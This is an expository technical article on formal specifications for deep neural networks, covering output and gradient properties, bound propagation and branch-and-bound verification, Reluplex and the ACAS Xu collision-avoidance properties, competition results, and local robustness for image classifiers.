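# Formal specifications for deep neural networks: properties of outputs and of gradients

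## What a formal specification of a trained network says

A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple layers, and training fits its numerical weights to data. A formal specification of such a network is a precise statement that, for every input in a given set, the result lies in a specified set. The idea comes from software engineering, where people have long written down what a program must do and then tried to prove that it does. The need is greater for networks in one respect, because a programmer can at least read the rules in ordinary code, but nobody can tell from reading a network's weights what it will do on a new input.

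Some requirements may be impossible to state mathematically. When a requirement can be stated, a program may still be unable to check whether a network of useful size meets it. Even a proof that the network meets the specification does not show that the specification matches what its author wanted.

### Precondition and postcondition

Once training stops, the weights are fixed and the network is a function f that maps an input vector x to an output vector f(x). A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. Much of the verification literature focuses on one such function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into finitely many regions and the network is a linear function plus a constant within each one.

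Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, write a specification as a pair (φ, ψ). The precondition φ is the set of inputs for which the requirement must hold. The postcondition ψ is the set in which the results must lie. If f(φ) stands for all the outputs that inputs in φ can produce, the network satisfies the specification when

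f(φ) ⊆ ψ.

A specification of this form is an output property, since it constrains the values that the network computes. A gradient property has the same form, f′(φ) ⊆ ψ, but it constrains f′(x), the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which measure how fast the output changes as each input coordinate changes. (Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights instead.) For a network with several outputs, these derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian. Gradient properties are most often used to cap the size of the derivatives, which limits how far noise in the input can move the output, or to require that the derivative for an input coordinate never changes sign, which means that the output only rises, or only falls, as that coordinate grows.

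The standard example of an output property comes from classification. A classifier computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the requirement that small disturbances leave the label alone as two sets:

φ = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε },  ψ = { y : yᵢ > yⱼ for every label j other than i }.

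Here x₀ is a given input, i its correct label and ε the largest disturbance allowed. If the norm ‖·‖ measures the largest change in any single coordinate, φ is a box around x₀. Boxes and other sets with flat sides are convenient because they can be described by linear inequalities, and most verification programs take φ and ψ in that form. Some natural preconditions don't have this form, such as the set of all images produced by rotating a photograph by up to a few degrees, which is curved. The program first has to enclose this set in a larger one with flat sides, and then has to prove the requirement for the added images as well.

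### What testing leaves open

The usual way to check a network is to run it on a finite sample of inputs from φ. This can refute the specification by finding one output that violates it, but it cannot prove the specification, because φ normally contains infinitely many inputs.

A heavy, well-aimed search can miss a counterexample that exists, even in ten dimensions. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with 26 small classifiers whose inputs consist of 10 to 75 numbers. Each network was trained to give the wrong label, by a very small margin, at ten chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else. Zhou and colleagues then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that hurts the correct label most. They used 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each and added a second suite of attacks.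 The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted failures. On the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from an input that the network classified correctly. Because these networks are artificial, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such failures.

### Kinds of specification

A local property covers the inputs around one given input. For example, it might require that every rotation of a particular photograph by at most five degrees still gets the label "car". A global property covers a region that no single input defines, such as the requirement that the predicted probability of default lie between 0 and 1 for every possible applicant. Global properties give the stronger guarantee, but they are harder to write for images and text because a single pixel or token value means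 little by itself. This is why much of the field works with local properties.

Specifications also differ in how many runs of the network they cover. A single-run specification requires each output to satisfy ψ by itself. A relational specification compares runs. For example, it may require a network to price a house at least as high as an otherwise identical house with fewer rooms. It may also compare two networks on the same input, such as a compressed model and the original. A probabilistic specification requires the output to satisfy ψ with at least a given probability, such as 0.99 when random noise is added to a sensor reading.

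These distinctions describe how a requirement is written, and not always the requirement itself. For example, the requirement that adding rooms must not lower the predicted price compares two runs of the network, but it can often be restated as a condition on the sign of a derivative, which a single gradient evaluation can refute. The choice of formulation matters a good deal for checking.

### The 2018 classification

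*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, collected the properties that researchers had been stating, often only implicitly, and classified them in two ways. The first is by meaning, and the second, borrowed from computer security, is by how many runs of the network are needed to show a violation. One run (a "trace") is enough for a trace property, while a hyperproperty requires comparing two or more. The table lists the main classes under both schemes.

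| Class | Requirement | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output relation | If P holds of the input, Q holds of the input and output | One run |
| Local robustness | Inputs near a given x keep its correct label | One run |
| Temporal specification | A network with memory behaves correctly over time | One run of many steps |
| Global robustness | Any two nearby inputs get similar outputs | Two runs |
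| Semantic invariance | Inputs that mean the same get the same output, e.g. a car shifted within the picture | Two runs |
| Monotonicity | An input ranked higher never gets an output ranked lower | Two runs |
| Group fairness | The chance of each output does not depend on a protected attribute | A population of runs |

Local robustness applies around a fixed input whose correct label is known, such as a photograph of a car, so a single misclassified variant violates it. Global robustness has no reference answer, so showing a violation takes a pair of inputs that are close together but get different outputs. It also requires a careful definition of "similar" outputs. If "similar" means "the same label" and the input region is connected, a chain of small steps links any two inputs, so only a classifier that gives every input the same label satisfies the requirement. Singh and colleagues use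 this classifier as an example of a network that is perfectly robust but has very low accuracy.

According to the survey, the properties in the table that need exactly two runs are in theory not much harder to verify than ordinary ones. The standard method is to treat two copies of the network as one larger network, with a single precondition that links the two inputs. In practice, a program that bounds each copy separately loses this link, and its bounds may then be too loose to prove anything, so specialised tools also track the difference between the copies layer by layer.

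The survey also includes classes of specification that do not describe a trained network, such as coverage goals for test suites, assumptions about the input distribution, and correctness conditions for the training algorithm. The most important of the remaining classes is the system-level specification. For example, an automatic emergency brake must keep the car's distance to every obstacle above a safe minimum while the car moves. The network in this system recognises objects in camera images, but the formula includes neither the images nor the labels. Seshia and colleagues prefer to state the requirement at this level because they consider a specification of the perception task very hard, if not impossible, to write.

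In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) illustrated the difficulty by asking how one specifies "a car". By then he classified properties along four independent lines: whole system or component, trace property or hyperproperty, yes-or-no or quantitative, and purpose. In the braking example, his analysis found several images that the network misclassified. Some of these errors were harmless to the car and at least one was a real hazard. A system-level specification can separate the two kinds, while a specification of the network alone would have counted them all the same. However, a system-level proof also has to cover the car, the controller and the road.

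### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that checks whether a network satisfies a specification. It reports that the property is proved, returns a counterexample (an input in φ whose output lies outside ψ), or returns "unknown" because its method was too coarse or it ran out of time.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound, so soundness alone does not make a tool useful. Papers differ slightly on when a verifier may report a violation. Liu and colleagues allow an incomplete verifier to return "violated" when its estimate of the possible outputs extends beyond ψ, even though the network may satisfy the property. Singh and colleagues follow a stricter convention, under which only an actual input that violates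 the property counts as a refutation.

A network small enough for pencil and paper shows how the methods work. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [0, 1], and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂.

The requirement is y ≥ −0.75 on the whole unit square, so φ is that square and ψ is the set of numbers from −0.75 upwards.

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer, for all inputs in the set at once. Its simplest form assigns each quantity an interval. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 1.5], so h₁ lies in [0, 1.5]. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1]. So y is at least 2·0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2·1.5 − 0 = 3. Because the lower limit is below −0.75 and no counterexample has been found, the result at this stage is "unknown".

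The requirement is in fact true. Each ReLU is either active (its argument is positive and passes through) or inactive (it returns zero), which makes four cases:

- both active: y = x₁ + 3x₂ − 1, which is at least −0.5 because x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5;
- only h₁ active: y = 2(x₁ + x₂) − 1, which is at least 0;
- only h₂ active: y = x₂ − x₁, which is at least −0.5 because x₁ ≤ 0.5;
- neither active: y = 0.

The smallest value is −0.5, at (0.5, 0), and the largest is 3, at (1, 1), so the true range is [−0.5, 3]. The interval calculation gave a lower bound of −1 because it allowed h₁ and h₂ to take their worst values independently. But h₂ reaches 1 only at (1, 0), where h₁ is 0.5 and y is 0.

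### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound resolves this by splitting the undecided problem into smaller ones and bounding each. In this example, splitting the range of x₁ at 0.5 and then at 0.75 is enough, and x₂ keeps its full range.

| Range of x₁ | h₁ | h₂ | y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] | [−1, 3] | undecided |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 2] | proved |
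| [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] | [−1, 3] | undecided |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0, 1.25] | [0, 0.75] | [−0.75, 2.5] | proved |
| [0.75, 1] | [0.25, 1.5] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 3] | proved |

The three proved pieces cover the square, so the requirement holds everywhere in it. An unfinished proof can also give a probabilistic guarantee. After the first cut, half the square is proved, so an input drawn uniformly at random from the square satisfies the requirement with probability at least one half.

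If the requirement were y ≥ −0.4, the point (0.5, 0) would be a counterexample. The borderline requirement y ≥ −0.5 is true, but interval bounds with cuts along the inputs never prove it, however many cuts one makes. Some piece always contains the point (0.5, 0) and points slightly to its right, and the computed lower bound on that piece is slightly below −0.5. Splitting on the ReLUs proves the requirement. The four cases above are such a split, and in each one y is a linear function that a standard solver can minimise. Since a ReLU network has finitely many ReLUs, splitting on them can make a verifier complete. However, the number of cases may double with each ReLU, and the problem is NP-complete in general, so complete verifiers run with a time limit.

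Better bounds reduce the need to split. Instead of an interval, a verifier can keep a linear function of the inputs below and above each quantity. For any slope λ between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least λz. With λ = 1/4 this gives h₁ ≥ (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)/4. From above, a straight line over [−1, 1] gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Put together,

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₂ − 0.75 ≥ −0.75,

and the requirement is proved with no cuts at all, because the two x₁ terms cancel. The slope matters: λ = 0 gives only −1 again, and λ = 1 gives −1.5, which is worse than plain intervals. One family of verifiers therefore searches for good slopes by gradient descent, for all the ReLUs of a network at once. The program that took first place in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, α,β-CROWN, combines this search with branch and bound, according to the organisers' report, Ladner, Kaulen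 and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Singh and colleagues report that bound-propagation methods have scaled to networks of about a million neurons or more than a hundred layers. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because the same method may prove a property of a large network and fail on a smaller one, depending on how wide φ is and how the developers trained the network.

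### Soundness on paper and in code

The mathematical argument that a verifier is sound covers its algorithm, not the program that implements it. Zhou and colleagues built their planted failures to test the programs, because a verifier that reports "proved" on a network with a known counterexample must contain a bug. Three established tools did so. On one network with an average-pooling layer (a layer that replaces small patches of an image by their mean), α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each declared all nine surviving cases proved under one of their splitting strategies. Both tools use the same library to compute bounds, and it assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap. When patches did overlap, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed it. The third tool, a 2023 version of Marabou, failed on other kinds of network, and its developers could only guess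 at the reasons.

One remedy, in principle, is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Such tools exist, but Zhou and colleagues point out that each is tied to one verifier. The competition mostly relies on disagreement between verifiers to expose errors. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. When two verifiers contradict each other, the one that reports a violation must produce the input that causes it. This catches a false proof only if another verifier can find the counterexample, and the planted ones were hard to find.

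Even a counterexample is not fully certain, because the theory assumes real numbers and computers round. In earlier years the organisers accepted inputs that violated the precondition by a tiny tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted a slightly relaxed version of it. In 2026 the input has to satisfy the precondition exactly. If the output then violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its answer does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in such borderline cases may depend on the software that runs the network.

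## ACAS Xu: output rules for an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes measurements of a nearby aircraft (the "intruder") and advises its own aircraft (the "ownship") to keep its course or turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten output properties for a set of prototype ACAS Xu networks and checked them with a new verifier. Verifier developers still use these networks and properties as a benchmark.

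### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry an alerting system called TCAS. The designers of its planned successor, ACAS X, treat collision avoidance as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to minimise collisions without raising needless alerts. They solve the problem in advance and store the solution in a table that maps sensor measurements to advice. For ACAS Xu, the unmanned variant, this table takes more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The developers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

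Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time τ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the developers reduced to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. This gives 45 networks. Each one takes the other five quantities as inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet;
- θ, the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the ownship's heading;
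- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's;
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second.

Angles are in radians, measured counterclockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is to the left. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and computes five scores, one for each advisory: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns are 3. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers select the class with the highest.

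Engineers can write global properties over these inputs because a distance of 1,500 feet, unlike a pixel value, means the same thing in every encounter. They can describe a whole class of situations by giving a range for each input, and a pilot can judge whether the advice for that class is reasonable. Together, the ranges form the property's precondition, which is a box in five dimensions.

### Three of the ten properties

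Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. The score for "clear of conflict", written y_COC, must not exceed a fixed threshold:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 ⟹ y_COC ≤ 1500.

The formula applies when the intruder is more than ten miles away and flies at no more than about 40 miles per hour, while the ownship flies at 780 or more. Inputs that the formula leaves out, such as the two angles, may take any value in the network's range.

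Property 2 has the same precondition but compares the scores with each other. "Clear of conflict" must never be the worst advisory, so at least one other advisory must have a higher score:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 ⟹ y_COC < y_j for some other advisory j.

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. "Clear of conflict" must not be the best advisory:

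One rule covers an intruder that is almost directly ahead and flying toward the ownship. It applies when the distance ρ between the aircraft is 1500 to 1800 feet, the angle θ to the intruder is within 0.06 radians of the ownship's heading, the intruder's relative heading ψ is at least 3.10 radians, and the speeds v_own and v_int are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. For every such input, the score for "clear of conflict" (COC) must be higher than the score for at least one other advisory, or y_COC > y_j for some j ≠ COC. Because the network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, this rule prevents it from recommending COC in this situation.

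The threshold in Property 1 is harder to interpret than the preconditions. The scores have no physical unit, and a score of 1,500 doesn't determine which advisory the system will give. If "clear of conflict" scored 1,400 and every other advisory 1,000, the network would satisfy Property 1 but the system would still advise a needless turn. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved Property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and found violations of Property 2 in 35, so at least 31 networks satisfy the threshold yet rank "clear of conflict" last for some distant, slow intruder.

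### Turning a property into a search

To check a property, a verifier negates it and searches for a counterexample. For Property 1, the question becomes whether any input in the box gives y_COC > 1500. For Property 2, the verifier looks for an input in the same box with

y_COC ≥ y_j for all four other advisories j,

and for Property 3 it looks for an input in the smaller box with

y_COC ≤ y_j for all four other advisories j.

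Solvers answer "SAT" (satisfiable) if such an input exists and "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) if none does, so "UNSAT" is the good news.

Each of these three negations is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, so a solver can check it in a single query. Other properties need several queries. Property 5, for example, requires "strong right" to be the best advisory when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Its negation is that at least one of the other four advisories scores as low as "strong right" or lower, so the verifier has to rule out four cases.

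### How Reluplex decides a query

Without the ReLUs, the query would be a system of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, could solve. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges. The algorithm moves one such variable at a time back into its range and adjusts the others to keep the equations true. If a variable is out of range and no permitted change to the variables it depends on can move it back, the system has no solution.

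Reluplex, whose name combines ReLU and simplex, extends this tolerance to the ReLUs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, the input b and the output f, and allows the relation f = max(0, b) to be violated temporarily. When it reaches a pair that violates it, it changes one of the values so that the relation holds.

A small example from Katz and colleagues shows the procedure. The network has one input x and computes

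y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which equals x when x lies between 0 and 1. The query asks whether an input in [0, 1] can produce an output in [0.5, 1]. Write b₁ = x and b₂ = −x for the values going into the two ReLUs, and f₁ and f₂ for the values coming out. All variables start at 0.

1. The output y is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y = f₁ + f₂, it raises f₁ to 0.5.
3. Now f₁ is 0.5 while b₁ is 0, so the first ReLU is broken. The algorithm raises b₁ to 0.5.
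4. Since b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, it sets x to 0.5 and b₂ to −0.5.
5. The second ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, which matches f₂. Every condition holds and x = 0.5 is the answer.

The algorithm never had to consider the active and inactive cases of each ReLU separately. On larger networks these repairs can repeat without making progress, so after five repairs of the same pair Reluplex splits the problem into two branches. One assumes that b is at least 0 and the ReLU is active, and the other assumes that b is at most 0 and the ReLU is inactive.

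Reluplex also tightens the range of each variable as it runs. If the example required an output of at least 1.5, these ranges would be enough to rule out a solution. Since x is at least 0, b₂ is never positive and the second ReLU contributes nothing. Since x is at most 1, the first contributes at most 1. The algorithm again needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs fixed the state of all the others. This matters because 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to enumerate.

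Katz and colleagues also gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple queries about the same networks, with a limit of four hours each. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest. It was fast partly because it used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The program measured the accumulated error at intervals and rebuilt its equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

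### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding such queries is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Here, checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network.

To show that the problem is also hard, they translate a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. One ReLU then evaluates the clause:

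1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The result is 0 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, which is the only way to make the clause false, and 1 otherwise. A final layer adds the results of all n clauses. The formula has a solution exactly when some choice of zeros and ones makes the network's output equal n. A fast method for such queries would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the translation must also exclude values such as 0.5, which can make a clause appear true when it has no clear truth value. For each variable x, the network can compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at both ends of the range and positive in between. A second output adds these terms, and the query requires the sum to be 0. Katz and colleagues instead require ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), for a small ε, to lie between 0 and ε. This fails to exclude 0.5, because their expression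 is 0 in the middle of the range. The theorem still holds if x − ReLU(2x − 1) is used instead.

### What the 2017 proofs and counterexamples showed

Katz and colleagues ran 171 combinations of network and property. Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five.

| Property | Requirement | Outcome in 2017 | Total time, finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
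| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" not the worst | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" not the best | 42 proved | 8 hours |
| 4 | Slower intruder ahead, flying away: "clear of conflict" not the best | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50 hours |
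| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 refuted | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 hours |

The width of the precondition strongly affected these times. In a separate experiment, Katz and colleagues checked whether one network's advisory stayed the same in small boxes around five chosen inputs. For one input, the proof took six seconds when each coordinate could move by 0.01 and about four hours when each could move by 0.1.

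The counterexample to Property 8 exposed a real fault, an input for which the network's advice disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of Property 2 were acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The fault lay in the property, which did not allow for this bias. A verifier reports both cases in the same way, because in each it has found an input that breaks the rule as written. Someone who knows the system has to examine the counterexample and decide whether to change the network or the rule.

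### The same benchmark in 2025

By 2025 the best tools could solve the benchmark easily. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 186 ACAS Xu queries, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, solved all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The queries included the five that Reluplex had not solved and Property 6, which had taken Reluplex more than two days. Better algorithms explain only part of this improvement, because the computers were also much more powerful, but nnenum solved every query without a graphics processor.

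| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Share of 186 settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 99.5% |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 98.4% |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 86.6% |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 59.1% |

SobolBox samples inputs and searches near those that give the most extreme outputs. Unlike the other tools, it reports a property as true when it finds no violation, which is not a proof. It received one penalty on this benchmark for an incorrect or unsupported answer.

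Some of the 47 counterexamples may not be faults in the system, because the competition checks Properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including cases that Katz and colleagues left out. For example, they did not check Property 3 on the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds. They give no reason, but it was probably because an intruder straight ahead is no emergency if the two aircraft will be at different altitudes for at least another minute. A violation on those networks is still useful for comparing verifiers, even if it has no bearing on safety.

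Two other benchmarks in the competition show that success on ACAS Xu does not carry over to every network of similar size. One consists of 100 3-SAT problems, half of which have a solution, translated into small ReLU networks with a construction inspired by the NP-completeness proof. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA settled all 100, but nnenum, which had a perfect record on ACAS Xu, settled only 44, including just nine of the 50 with no solution.

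The other benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites the networks in existing queries, some of them from ACAS Xu, so that each network computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. It changes ReLUs whose state was fixed over the whole precondition into ReLUs that can be either active or inactive. The specification also stays the same, so the extra difficulty comes only from how the weights represent the function. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the queries, and the next best tool settled 35%.

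### One advisory and a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of a network, which produces one advisory. The proofs do not establish that ACAS Xu achieves its purpose, which is to keep two aircraft apart over an encounter that may involve many advisories.

At the speeds in Property 3's precondition, two aircraft flying head-on approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second. They are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they would meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by less than three degrees and moves it sideways by about 22 feet. If the aircraft are already at the same altitude, a system that gave its first alert at this point would satisfy Property 3 but be useless.

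Property 3 also doesn't specify which way the aircraft should turn. If the networks alternated between "strong left" and "strong right", every advisory would satisfy the property, but the aircraft would weave slightly and fly more or less straight towards the intruder. A property that constrains each advisory separately can't rule this out unless it specifies the correct direction.

A closed-loop specification covers the network together with the motion of the aircraft. At each step, the network chooses an advisory, the ownship turns accordingly, both aircraft move, and the new positions become the next inputs. The advisory also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. The specification requires that, from every starting state in a given set, the aircraft never come closer than a stated distance while at the same altitude. It needs assumptions that are not in the ten properties, such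 as how the intruder flies, how quickly the ownship responds and how accurate the sensors are.

The direct way to check such a requirement is to start with a set of states and compute, step by step, every state that can follow. The amount of computation grows quickly. If different states in the set lead to different advisories, the verifier must follow each possibility, and five advisories over ten steps allow almost ten million sequences. The equations of motion also involve sines and cosines, so the verifier has to enclose the true set of states in a simpler, larger set at each step, and the excess grows over time. Liu and colleagues left closed-loop safety out of their survey of verification algorithms.

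Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice prevents collisions, but they suggested a way to approach the question. They cite 2015 work by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, who analysed an ACAS X controller in the form of a lookup table and looked for regions in which no collision can occur. A similar analysis could supply better output properties for the networks. If the equations of motion show that an advisory is dangerous in a region of states, the matching property is that the network never ranks that advisory best there. The precondition would then come from the physics of the encounter, whereas the ten original properties rely on numbers chosen by an engineer. The regions would probably have curved boundaries, so a verifier would first have to cover them with boxes.

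Another approach replaces the network with something simpler before analysing the motion. One of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe applies it to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The verifier has to prove that, within a small region of positions and headings, the steering command stays within a fixed margin of a linear formula:

Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u.

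Here x describes the state, A and b define the linear formula, and l and u are the lower and upper margins. Once this is proved, the closed-loop analysis can use the formula and its margins in place of the network. Five tools settled all 60 queries, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. SobolBox gave the same answers, but its 59 positive answers are not proofs.

The controller needs a camera image, but the inputs with physical meaning are the aircraft's position and heading. The benchmark therefore includes a second network that generates the image from the position, the heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. This reduces the input to four numbers and makes it possible to write a property over a whole region of states. However, the proof covers only the images that this second network can generate, and a real taxiway may look different.

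A third method is to find a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside, which removes the need to follow the encounter step by step. The proof only has to show that every state in the set leads to a state in the set after one step. If the equations of motion are built into the network, this becomes an ordinary output property. The competition had 12 such queries, drawn from control tasks with two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN settled them all, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Aircraft collision avoidance was not among the tasks described, and the real ACAS Xu loop is more complicated because it switches networks with each advisory.

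### Degrees of severity

Another limitation of the ten properties is that they do not distinguish violations by severity. Property 5 requires "strong right" when an intruder approaches from the left at close range. A network that advised "weak right" would violate it, and so would one that advised "strong left" and turned the aircraft towards the intruder. The verifier reports both as counterexamples without ranking them.

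Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, argue that allowing only a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict makes properties either too strict or too permissive. They propose that the analyst also write down a hierarchy of outputs that groups similarly tolerable errors. Their main example is a robot that reads road signs. If it mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign, both signs still belong to a group of safety-critical signs, and the robot can slow down for any sign in that group. Mistaking the stop sign for a sign that permits 50 miles per hour is much worse, because that sign is outside the group.

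The method uses the output ranges that bound propagation already computes. Suppose the network outputs the sign with the highest score, and for every image in the precondition the score for "stop" lies in [1, 3], the score for "yield" lies in [2, 4], and all other scores stay below 1. Because the ranges for "stop" and "yield" overlap, an ordinary verifier cannot determine which of them the network will output, and it must either split the problem further or return "unknown". However, the ranges guarantee that the answer will be one of these two signs. Marzari and colleagues call this result "abstract safe" because every possible answer lies in an acceptable group, even though the exact answer is uncertain.

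The same idea applies to Property 5. The strictest level would accept only "strong right", the next would accept either right turn, and the last would accept any advisory. Suppose the verifier finds that "strong right" scores between 10 and 14, "weak right" between 12 and 18, and every other advisory at least 20. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so only the two right turns are possible. The strict property remains undecided, but the verifier has proved that the network will advise a turn away from the intruder.

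Marzari and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier and on a simulated task in which a robot cooperates with a person. In the robot task, they used the hierarchy to rank attacks on the network by the severity of the resulting errors. On images, they found cases that a standard verifier classifies as "not robust" even though the errors stayed within a tolerable group. The problem remains NP-hard, but a verifier may finish sooner if it can stop at a coarser level instead of splitting until it has an exact answer.

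Each level of the hierarchy is an ordinary output property with a wider postcondition, so an analyst could get much the same information by checking several properties in turn. The proposal's advantages are that one calculation can serve all the levels and that the analyst has to decide in advance which errors are worse. Marzari and colleagues accept that this decision is subjective and depends on the application.

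A ranking of advisories alone would be too simple for collision avoidance. Advising "weak right" instead of "strong right" is harmless when the intruder is ten miles away but could be fatal at 300 feet. The ranking would have to change with the distance, the speeds and the time left to correct the error, and working out how requires modeling the rest of the encounter.

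## Image classifiers: one label for every small change to an image

An engineer can describe a class of aircraft encounters with a range for each input, but no list of pixel ranges describes "images of a pedestrian". A pedestrian may be near or far, in a raincoat or half hidden by a pram, and the same person photographed at night produces very different pixel values. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, 2020) considers the requirement that a car detect and avoid every pedestrian in any image, whatever the weather or camera angle, and points out that nobody has an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like. A formula that picked out exactly the images containing pedestrians would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, making the network unnecessary.

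### Local robustness

Researchers get around this with local robustness, which starts from an image x₀ that a person has already labelled. With c for the correct class, f_j(x) for the score of class j and ε for the radius, the requirement is:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j other than c.

The formula relies on the human label, rather than a description of the class, and on the assumption that a change of size ε cannot turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. This limits how large ε can be. If two images with different labels differ by at most 0.2 in every pixel, no network can be robust on both at a radius of 0.1, because the image halfway between them lies within 0.1 of each and would need both labels.

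Most image benchmarks limit the largest change in any single pixel value, so the precondition is a box. Image files usually store colours as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which developers rescale to the range from 0 to 1, so ε = 1/255 lets every value move by one step, an invisible change. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Each can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step, so there are up to 3³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

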